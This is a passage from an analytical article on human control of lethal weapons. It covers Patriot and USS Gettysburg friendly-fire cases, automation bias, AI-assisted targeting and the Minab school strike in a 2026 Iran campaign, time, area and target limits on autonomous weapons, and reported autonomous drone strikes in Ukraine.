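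- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. So the crew could have prevented the attack, and had more time than the officer in the example above, but it had reasons to fire from its training and from what its screen showed.

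Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Accounts of the cause differ. According to Central Command, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. The published summary did not explain how the operators confused a plane with a much faster missile.

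According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had produced a false missile track, so there was no real missile to confuse the F/A-18 with. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before anything fired. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

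If Hawley is right, a person took the step that released the weapon but did not intend to attack anything. On either account, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because several radars can make the same mistake for the same reason. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought undeserved, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

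The Defense Science Board (2005), another panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot engaged two friendly aircraft by mistake, about one for every 20,000 sorties. Yet those mistakes made up two of the 11 engagements Hawley counts because, as on the road with few army trucks, real targets were rare.

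The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It asked for more operator control over major actions, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also asked for reliable identification friend or foe (IFF) and safe return corridors for aircraft.

### When the person makes the same mistake

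Giving operators more control does not help if they misunderstand the situation. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by Houthi drones and cruise missiles, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed within one or two plane lengths of another F/A-18.

The captain of the USS Gettysburg decided to shoot. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigators found that the ship's IFF and data link had been failing, that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down, and that others ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship had worked with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Task & Purpose quotes the investigators as calling the captain's decision "neither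 reasonable nor prudent", but they added that action at multiple levels could have prevented it.

The Gettysburg and Tornado cases, 21 years apart, both involved broken IFF, a poor shared picture, and people who were expecting missiles. Unlike in the Tornado case, little of the blame for the Gettysburg case can be put on an automatic firing mode.

### Trust in automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Hawley considers it a major cause of the Patriot shootdowns. The general who asked him for help in 2004 described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right, and that they lose the skills they would need to take over. He calls a system with a poorly trained crew a "de facto fully automated system", even if someone is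 at the controls.

Experiments can show how common automation bias is, whereas accident inquiries cannot because they leave out crews that correctly overrule the machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

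The participants were members of the public who answered a survey without facing an incoming missile or having colleagues to protect, so the results do not give an error rate for trained crews. They do suggest that a short introductory course might make operators trust the system more without improving their judgement. In line with that finding, Hawley wants crews to train for longer on hard cases, including ones in which the system is wrong, so that they learn when to trust it. After 2003 the Army added such cases to its courses but did not make the training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests whenever events did not follow the script.

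Too little trust in automation is also dangerous. If twenty ballistic missiles arrive together and the crew checks each one, some will get through. Hawley supports automatic operation for attacks on that scale.

### How long anyone looked at each target in Iran

A military sets its own pace in a bombing campaign, whereas in missile defence the attacker sets it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 in the first month. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps plan strikes. According to officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system identified priority targets and helped choose weapons.

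A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but this average does not show how long anyone spent considering each target. At the same pace, fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, or one officer could have approved thirty at once. The average over the first month was slower, at about one target every 200 seconds, but it does not show how carefully each target was considered either.

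Much of the work on a target is done before a commander is asked to approve the strike. Former military leaders told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that Central Command keeps a target list built up over decades and examined by military lawyers, and that reviewers normally recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The final approval may still be hurried. In an imagined case in The Cove, an Australian commander has 90 seconds to approve a target, and the legal adviser has 30. An allied intelligence team has watched the target for sixteen hours, but the commander has never met its members and does not know how they worked.

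A log can record that someone approved a strike, but not whether the decision was informed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators' time for reviewing intelligence in such campaigns was "exceedingly small". Even a reported time for each target may not establish whether decisions were informed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza recommended by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military rejected the magazine's account and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

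### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Two officials told The Intercept that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission said in September it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

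The number of dead is uncertain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, and in March The Intercept reported at least 175 people.

The school had its own website and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, inside whose perimeter it had once been. Amnesty International's study of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Sources told CNN that the target-development software carried alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's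 *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

AI's contribution is still in dispute. Albergotti's sources blame human analysts and a target list that predated the AI tools. O'Connor cites reports that blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The Decoder says that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. None of these accounts establishes that an AI model proposed the school as a target.

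Maven is decision-support software, and people approved the strikes. None of the reporting suggests that the missile selected the school as its target, so Minab is not a case of an autonomous weapon going wrong. If CNN's sources are right, the software prompted people to check and they did not, so it is not a simple case of automation bias either.

The enemy did not force the pace either. The building had stood there for years, so the strike on the compound could have waited a day for someone to compare an old satellite image with a new one. By contrast, planners may have good reason to hit missile launchers and commanders in the first hours, before they can move.

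### Which remedies gain time

One remedy is to give each person fewer targets. Against twenty slow missiles, four officers would each have nearly nine seconds per missile, whereas one officer alone would have two. Against the fast missiles, an officer with only one missile to handle would still have just three seconds. The officers would also have to make sure they didn't all fire at the same missile, and the Karbala case is a warning that several crews can talk one another into the same error.

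A limit works much better for planned strikes. If every target needed at least ten minutes of one person's attention, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, which is a small demand on a large headquarters. But spending ten minutes on an out-of-date file would not have saved the school, and a second reviewer reading the same file would probably have agreed with the first. The Cove proposes that a legal adviser ask whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. At Minab, a rule would also have needed to cover the age of the evidence, for instance by blocking approval until someone had looked at a recent image.

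Authorising fire in advance lets a commander decide at a calmer time. The commander can define which speeds, directions and heights count as hostile, and ban automatic fire in the corridors that returning aircraft use. Narrower criteria might have spared the Tornado, though they could also have missed an unfamiliar missile.

Pauses have a mixed record. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the symbol had been a real anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew could have died while waiting. The standby order that followed was sensible but badly designed, because one ambiguous word could end the pause and release the weapon, as it did. A separate command to fire would have been safer. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force required its own specific authorisation for every Patriot shot. Hawley says this took the system out of the fight, because ballistic missiles arrive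 too quickly for crews to wait for approval. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened the defence. The Defense Innovation Board's proposed "circuit breakers" would have the same problem with fast attacks, and an enemy who knew what triggered them could use decoys to set them off before attacking.

Limiting automatic fire to defence against incoming objects removes many of the hardest choices. The crew does not have to decide whether a person on the ground is a fighter, and the danger of holding fire is obvious. Yet both Patriot batteries were defending themselves or others when they killed three airmen. Automatic defence is safest where no friendly or civilian aircraft could be mistaken for the threat, so a commander should be ready to switch it off when many aircraft are returning, even if the enemy still has missiles.

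Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot in 2003 and later advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. Checking takes no time away from the decision, and it is the only way to learn whether any of these limits work. In July, more than four months after the Minab strike, military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind it, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

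## Limits on time, area and target set before launch

Pre-launch limits restrict where a weapon may attack, for how long, what it may attack and how often. These instructions are stored in the weapon, so they do not change if a jammer cuts the crew's link or a fast attack leaves a supervisor no time to act. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within such limits or stop.

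The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted in December 2025 by the governmental expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, called on states to limit the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements that a weapon can undertake by itself. It also called for weapons that cannot significantly change their own mission parameters without a person's involvement, including by learning in real time. Without that restriction, the software could loosen the commander's limits after launch.

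The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted after a few delegations demanded late changes. In November the review conference gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The list is a useful guide to what a commander can set, but for now it is not binding.

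### Area and duration

An area limit restricts a weapon's attacks to an area that someone has studied. The commander has to know what is in that area, and the weapon has to measure its own position. An enemy who spoofs satellite navigation can make the weapon calculate that it is inside the area when it is over a village outside it.

Engineers can program the weapon to compare its satellite position with the position estimated from its camera and motion sensors, and to hold fire if the two disagree. Some uncertainty will remain, so if the weapon's position could be wrong by 300 metres in any direction, it should not attack within 300 metres of the boundary. In a box one kilometre on each side, that margin leaves a square 400 metres on each side, or only 16% of the area, where the weapon can attack.

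A duration limit stops the weapon from attacking after the commander's information about the area is out of date. It relies on a clock and an estimate of how quickly the area changes. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by a second or two a day, so a weapon with its own clock will stop on time even if every signal it receives is false. A weapon that takes the time from satellites lacks this protection, because a spoofer can alter the time too.

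A time limit also restricts the harm a navigation failure can cause. If a drone flies at 60 km/h and must stop after ten minutes, it cannot attack anything more than 10 km from where it took off, even if it has miscalculated its position.

An enemy can usually evade a weapon limited by time and area by leaving the area or hiding until time runs out. A truck crew might wait under a bridge, for example. The attacker's mission then fails, but no one else is endangered. The more serious weakness is that neither limit accounts for changes inside the area. If a family drives in during the fourth minute, the weapon is still within both limits, so neither prevents an attack.

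### Target profile and minimum confidence

A target profile restricts a weapon to a chosen category of target. It relies on the recogniser, which decoys and paint can fool, and on intelligence about what the enemy uses. The profile can be wrong even if the recogniser identifies an object correctly. Both armies in Ukraine use Soviet-designed tanks, so identifying a tank as a T-72 does not show which side it belongs to.

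An object's status can also change while its appearance stays the same. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers, making it a lawful target, and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. It notes that this restriction appeared in earlier drafts of the experts' text but was missing from the draft report they considered in 2026.

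The restriction would be a military disadvantage, because the weapon could no longer attack a van full of shells. That seems acceptable, since a crew that had watched the van being loaded could still attack it with a weapon they aimed themselves.

The ICRC also wants to ban target profiles that represent people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using them would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may match the profile just as well as one who is fighting.

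However narrow the target profile, the weapon still selects targets within it. Even a profile for one model of rocket launcher describes a class of targets. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript from September, the experts' chair distinguished between a particular formation and a class of targets, much as the Pentagon does.

Engineers also limit the weapon before launch by setting the recogniser's score threshold, or minimum confidence. In the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019), a collection of submissions from outside the Pentagon, Lydia Kostopoulos of LKcyber proposed an "algorithm confidence" rating to help people decide how to use intelligence produced by software. When the link is down, nobody can read such a rating, so the weapon can only apply the preset threshold.

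A strict threshold prevents attacks on doubtful matches but not on good decoys, and it is less effective when the weapon scores the same object repeatedly. A camera that scores a van 30 times a second does so 18,000 times in ten minutes, and each time a glint or a shadow could push the score above the threshold. Engineers can require the score to stay high for several seconds, which filters out a momentary error but not a van that resembles an army truck from above.

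### Number of engagements

A cap on engagements limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. A drone that explodes on impact can attack only once, so caps matter more for a group of drones or a vehicle with a magazine. If a commander launches 100 drones with a cap of one attack each, the group can still make 100 attacks.

To limit a group of drones to ten attacks in total, the drones would have to report each attack to one another, and jamming could block the reports. The commander can avoid this by arming only ten of them. An enemy can use up any cap with decoys, but the attacker mainly loses ammunition.

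Unlike the target profile and the confidence score, limits on area, duration and number can be enforced by a small program separate from the recogniser, because the program only has to compare a position, a time or a count with a stored value. In his comments to the Defense Innovation Board, Amir Husain of the AI company SparkCognition described this approach, in which a transparent program checks the actions a neural network recommends and blocks any that cross a hard boundary. Testers can examine nearly everything such a program might do, though they must still test the sensors that feed it.

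### Automatic deactivation

When its time limit expires, the weapon has to become safe by itself. The experts' draft allows for three methods. A self-destruct mechanism blows the weapon up, self-neutralisation makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when an essential part, usually a battery, is exhausted. All three protect people who come across the weapon later, though a self-destruct mechanism can hurt anyone nearby when it goes off.

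Rules of this kind are more than a century old. A 1907 Hague convention forbids navies from laying unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of the person who laid them no longer controlling them. It also bans torpedoes that remain live after missing their target.

Self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail. The 1996 protocol on landmines allows up to 10% of anti-personnel mines delivered remotely, for instance by artillery, to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. It also requires a back-up, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If 1,000 drones found no target and their self-destruct mechanisms only just met the 30-day standard, about 100 could be left armed on the ground. A back-up that met the protocol's standard would reduce that to about one after 120 days.

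The trigger for deactivation matters as much as how well the deactivation works. In 2019 the Arms Control Association recommended that AI weapons automatically disarm or return to base whenever they lose contact with their operators. An enemy could then defeat all of them by jamming their communications. A timer works whether or not the enemy is jamming, and it gives the enemy no new way to switch the weapon off. But the weapon stays dangerous until the time is up, so the commander has to keep the time short.

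### Cruise missiles, torpedoes, mines and Harpy

Armed forces have long used weapons that people cannot steer after launch. These weapons differ greatly in how much remains undecided at launch.

| Weapon | What people fix before launch | What is still open | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | A route and a particular target | Course corrections | Over an hour for a 1,000 km flight |
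| Air-to-air missile that locks on after launch | A direction, and usually one aircraft | Which object the seeker finds there | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Homing torpedo | A patch of water and a library of sounds | Which vessel it pursues | Minutes |
| CAPTOR mine | A position on the seabed and the sounds of submarines | Which submarine, and when | Months |
| Harpy | An area and a range of radar frequencies | Which radar, and when | Up to nine hours |

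A Tomahawk compares the terrain below it with stored maps to find its way to a place someone has chosen. The situation there can change during the flight, but the missile will not pick another target. A torpedo has more freedom, but only within a small area and for a short time. It would be dangerous in peacetime shipping lanes, but the submarine's crew normally fires it at a vessel they have been tracking.

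CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy introduced in the late 1970s, had far looser limits on time. It was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. It listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and released the torpedo when a submarine came close enough. A commander could accept a wait of months because the target profile was so narrow. Almost every submerged submarine is a warship, so the risk to civilians was small. A friendly or neutral submarine was still at risk, so the navy had to keep track of where it had laid the mines.

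The Harpy's target profile works well for distinguishing radars from houses and cars, but some civilian radars use frequencies close to military ones. An enemy crew can also switch its radar off and wait.

### MITRE's argument that AI changes little

In *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, delivered in January 2019, Niewood (2019) argued for treating AI weapons as a continuation of these older ones. Speaking for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, he pointed out that Tomahawks, air-to-air missiles and torpedoes already make "decisions" about where to go after launch, so the human "has given up control and decision making" whether or not the weapon contains AI. He argued that the decision that matters ethically is whether to launch, which a person still makes by weighing the risk to others against the risk to the force.

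Niewood's examples of weapons that leave human control at launch were acceptable largely because of their limits. The Tomahawk flies to a chosen target, the torpedo searches a limited area of sea for a few minutes, and neither has to find a truck among farm vehicles. He is right that giving up control at launch is nothing new, and it would be odd to object to an AI weapon on that ground alone while accepting torpedoes. But older autonomous weapons could search only for targets with a distinctive signal, such as radars, ships and submarines, which kept most of them away from streets and houses. A weapon with a camera and a neural network can search a village, so AI allows commanders to make the same kind of launch decision in places where older weapons would have been useless.

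Niewood also conceded that AI may make a weapon harder to test and its decisions harder to follow in real time. He treated these problems as secondary, but both affect the launch decision. A commander who doesn't know how often the weapon mistakes a tractor for a truck can't properly judge the risk to others, even though a human still decides whether to launch.

Niewood's better argument is that AI could make weapons safer. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to some reports, the ship's combat system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. He suggested that a missile with an AI seeker might have recognised the airliner and shut off its fuze. He also imagined a Claymore mine that would explode only if its sensor detected adult-sized people carrying weapons.

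Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told the Board that none of these benefits requires full autonomy, since software can be used only to prevent attacks. This works well for the missile, because if software can only cancel a shot that a person has ordered, its mistakes spare real targets but do not create new victims. The mine is a harder case because, although the sensor would be an improvement on a tripwire, a farmer with a rifle or a soldier about to surrender would match its target profile.

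### One deployment decision

Suppose a commander wants to send an autonomous drone to look for enemy trucks in a farming district. The drone could spend two hours searching a box four kilometres on each side, where scouts count 12 civilian vehicles and expect one more to arrive during the search. Or it could spend the same time searching a box one kilometre on each side, around the wood where scouts last saw the trucks.

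The small box has a sixteenth of the area. If the civilian vehicles are spread evenly, it should contain 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75 of them on average. Its boundary is a quarter as long, so about a quarter as many vehicles should cross it, or 0.25. The expected number of wrongful selections is:

(civilian vehicles present at launch + later arrivals) × chance of misidentifying each

If the recogniser mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for army trucks, the large box gives (12 + 1) × 0.02 = 0.26 and the small one gives (0.75 + 0.25) × 0.02 = 0.02. Over 100 such missions, the commander should expect about 26 wrongful selections in the large box and two in the small one. Other error rates give these results:

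| Chance of misidentifying each civilian vehicle | Large box | Small box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The small box with a 10% recogniser error rate is safer than the large box with a 2% error rate. To make the large box as safe as the small one is at 2%, engineers would need to cut the error rate to about 0.15%, and testers would need roughly 2,000 independent trials without an error to show that it was that low. The commander can reduce the risk by the same amount by redrawing the box, and the only drawback is a smaller chance of finding the trucks.

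That drawback may be large. Suppose the trucks have a 90% chance of being in the large box and only a 30% chance of being in the small one, and the drone always finds them if they are there. The commander would need three times as many missions with the small box. Even so, it would produce about 0.07 wrongful selections for each successful search, compared with 0.29 for the large box.

Shortening the search helps much less here. If it lasted ten minutes instead of two hours, the figure for the large box would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24, because nearly all the civilian vehicles were there at the start. (A drone with only ten minutes might not see them all, so the real drop could be bigger.)

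The formula assumes that the scouts' count is correct, that every vehicle has the same chance of being mistaken for a truck, and that the drone classifies each vehicle only once. A drone that circles for two hours may classify the same tractor many times. If each look carried an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in ten looks would be about 18%.

Mistakes can also come in groups. If all the civilian vehicles are the same model of farm lorry, the recogniser may get every one of them right or every one wrong. The average could still be 0.26 wrongful selections per mission, with none in 98 missions and 13 in each of two others. A cap on engagements gives the most protection in that case. A single drone with one warhead, for example, could hit only one of the lorries.

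The figures in the table are not enough to decide whether the commander may launch. The formula counts a tractor with one driver and a bus with forty passengers as one vehicle each. It leaves out what destroying the trucks would achieve and whether the crew could use a fibre-optic drone instead. A risk of 0.02 wrongful selections per mission also looks negligible, but an army may run such missions constantly, and the risk adds up to 20 wrongful selections over 1,000 missions. The calculation is most useful for comparing two versions of the same mission, because many of these unknowns are the same in both.

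### How quickly information ages

The expected single arrival in two hours is a rate of 0.5 an hour. If vehicles arrive independently at a steady rate r, the chance that at least one has arrived after time t is:

1 − e^(−rt)

If civilians enter an empty area at an average rate of 0.5 arrivals an hour, the chance that any have entered is about 8% after ten minutes, 22% after half an hour, 39% after an hour and 63% after two hours. After nine hours, the Harpy's maximum flight time, it is about 99%. So a report that an area was empty of civilians may be good enough for a short attack but almost useless for a long one.

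The time limit should run from when someone last observed the area, which is usually before the launch. If the last picture was 20 minutes old when the drone took off, and the drone flew for ten minutes and searched for another ten, the picture would be 40 minutes old by the end. The chance of an arrival during those 40 minutes would be 28%, even though the commander had set a ten-minute search.

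A commander can also use the formula to set the time limit. If the commander would accept a 5% chance of an arrival, the limit at this arrival rate is about six minutes from the last look. On a road with one arrival every 20 hours, the limit for the same 5% chance is about an hour.

Real traffic is rarely this steady. It can surge when a curfew ends, a factory shift changes, or shelling sends families onto the road. The attack can also bring people in, because neighbours and ambulance crews come to help after an explosion. This is a strong reason to make a weapon with several shots stop after its first hit until someone has looked at the area again.

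### At sea, on an emptied front line and in a town

In its 2019 submission to the Board, the ICRC asked governments to consider limits on targets, time and movement, and whether the place of use is populated. The invented figures below show how much the setting can matter, assuming that each search lasts half an hour and the recogniser again misidentifies 2% of civilian vessels or vehicles.

| Setting | Box | Civilian objects present | Arrivals in half an hour | Expected wrongful selections |
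|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 20 km by 20 km | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Emptied front line | 1 km by 1 km | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Town | 1 km by 1 km | 200 | 150 | 7 |

At sea, a large box can be fairly safe because it contains so little. Ships are also slow. A freighter at 30 km/h takes 40 minutes to cross the box, and the commander may see it on radar well before it enters. Many merchant ships broadcast their identity and position, although a ship can switch the signal off or send a false one. But the figure is low partly because it counts vessels instead of passengers, and one mistake could hit a ferry carrying hundreds of people.

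The figure is lowest for the emptied front line, but the count behind it is also the least reliable. The few people who refuse to leave may be in cellars when the reconnaissance drone passes, and volunteers may drive in to fetch them. The calculation also leaves out soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, who may be most at risk there. If the two sides' positions are mixed, the commander's own troops are also in danger.

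In the town, the same weapon would be expected to make seven wrongful selections in half an hour. To bring that down to 0.02, the recogniser would have to misidentify no more than about one civilian vehicle in 17,500, and testers would need more than 50,000 error-free trials to show that it met this standard. The true error rate would probably be higher among buildings than in the open. If the commander reduces the area to one courtyard and the time to one minute, the risk becomes much smaller, but someone has already more or less chosen the target and the drone needs only terminal guidance.

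### When to shorten, narrow, supervise or refuse

A commander should shorten the mission when the danger comes mainly from people who might arrive, as on the emptied front line. This works best if the target is already in the area. Looking again just before launch also helps, because it updates the information without shortening the weapon's search time.

If civilians are already in the attack area, the commander should shrink it, as in the farming district. Narrowing the target profile helps when the enemy has something distinctive worth attacking, such as a rocket launcher, and the commander can leave the trucks to another weapon.

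Supervision is worth adding when the area may change during the search and a person would have time to notice and intervene. The limits should still be tight enough to be adequate if the link fails, because the enemy can try to cut it. One solution is to store two sets of limits in the weapon. A drone might search for an hour while a pilot is watching, but have only two minutes to finish or stop once the link is lost.

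The commander should refuse the mission if nobody can give a credible estimate of how many civilians are in the area where the weapon will operate, or if nobody has tested the weapon in similar conditions. The same applies if the targets are military only because of how the enemy is using them that day, or if weapons that fail to deactivate would land where people live. Sometimes the limits that would make a mission safe enough also leave the weapon almost no chance of finding its target. The commander then needs better reconnaissance or a different weapon, because loosening the limits would bring back the risk they were meant to prevent.

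## Strikes made without a working link in Ukraine

In mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, programmed to attack anything in a chosen area. The area is the only pre-launch limit mentioned in the account. In July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. A few days earlier, a newspaper column had said that Ukraine's Hornet drones were striking targets "all without human intervention", but this is the weakest of the three claims.

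| | Bakhmut, 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Hornets, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people chose | An area | One petrol station and a type of object to hit | A section of road, target priorities and, by one unit's policy, each target |
| What the software chose | Everything it attacked | The exact object to hit at the station | Possible targets to show the operator, though it can also select alone |
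| The link | Deliberately absent | Absent by design | Working in the best-documented flights |
| Reported result | Hits on "a couple of soldiers" and a truck | Three civilians dead after the drone hit a wall | Many filmed strikes on trucks |
| Main evidence | One drone maker's word | Wreckage that Ukrainian investigators examined | An officer's interview and a reporter's visit to a crew |

### The test near Bakhmut

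Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, disclosed the test in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He did so at a Ukrainian embassy press event, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

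The drones never had a link to their crew, so Russian jammers had none to attack. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." The crew could not see any video or call the drones off.

The people who launched the drones decided where and when to attack. Kokhanovskyy's published remarks do not cover how large the area was, how recently anyone had looked at it or what the target profile contained. He said that "everything it sees will be killed", which sounds like a sales claim, since ten drones can't kill everything in an area. If the software accepted any person or vehicle as a target, it would have made no exception for a wounded soldier or a resident who had stayed behind.

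Afterwards, operators flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck. If each hit took one drone, the other seven are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found no target or hit something the operators didn't notice. Finding a body on an inspection flight doesn't establish what the software detected or whether the soldier was trying to surrender.

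The Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media wrote in August that Kokhanovskyy's statements were still the only evidence of the test. He also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting, and that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. But the result he described was modest, and the test did not require exotic technology. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who develops AI for drones, told The Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations. The test probably happened in some form, but Kokhanovskyy is the only source for its details.

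### The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the Zaporizhzhia strike is much better. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in The New York Times, Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team. They concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station and that, once it was close, its software was to choose exactly what to hit, most likely propane tanks.

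Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found a drone with no antennas for communicating with an operator. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering by radio. It does not establish that the software selected targets, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need a link either.

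The drone contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were not encrypted, so they could view stored terrain images that helped the drone stay on course. They also examined code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. This code is the only evidence directly about target selection, and the public has only the officials' description of it.

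Journalists checked part of the account. Officials showed them the wreckage of two such drones that had not exploded. The journalists photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the New York Times article shows no wreckage from the fatal drone, as Meduza points out. The same kind of computer has been found in several other Russian weapons, so finding one does not prove what its software did. As a party to the war, Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. The evidence that the drone had no working link is therefore stronger than the evidence of what its software did in the last seconds.

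It is unclear whether the drone was fully autonomous, as headlines called it, under the Pentagon's definitions. It was semi-autonomous if the propane tanks at one chosen station count as a "specific target group", because the operators had then selected the target, but autonomous if its software would have attacked any propane tank it came across. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The operators did not select the three people who died, but they did select the station.

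The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded against a wall before reaching the propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The failure was in flying the route, which a test of target recognition alone would not have revealed. Nothing suggests that the software mistook people for tanks.

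A drone flying to stored coordinates or a human pilot with a poor picture might have hit the same wall. With a good picture, a pilot might have steered round the building or broken off the attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said the drone had been "trained in virtual reality". If the simulator left out buildings like this one, that could help explain the crash, but nobody has shown that it did.

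If the drone had worked as intended, it would have set off propane tanks at a petrol station in a city and could have killed more people. The operators created that danger when they chose the station. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres.

### Whether Hornets choose their own targets

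The Hornet is a cheap foam drone with a wingspan of about two metres, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. In June 2026 Ukraine was using it to hunt Russian supply trucks far behind the front. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), said that "fully artificial intelligence-powered" Hornets had struck targets in Mariupol that month without human intervention.

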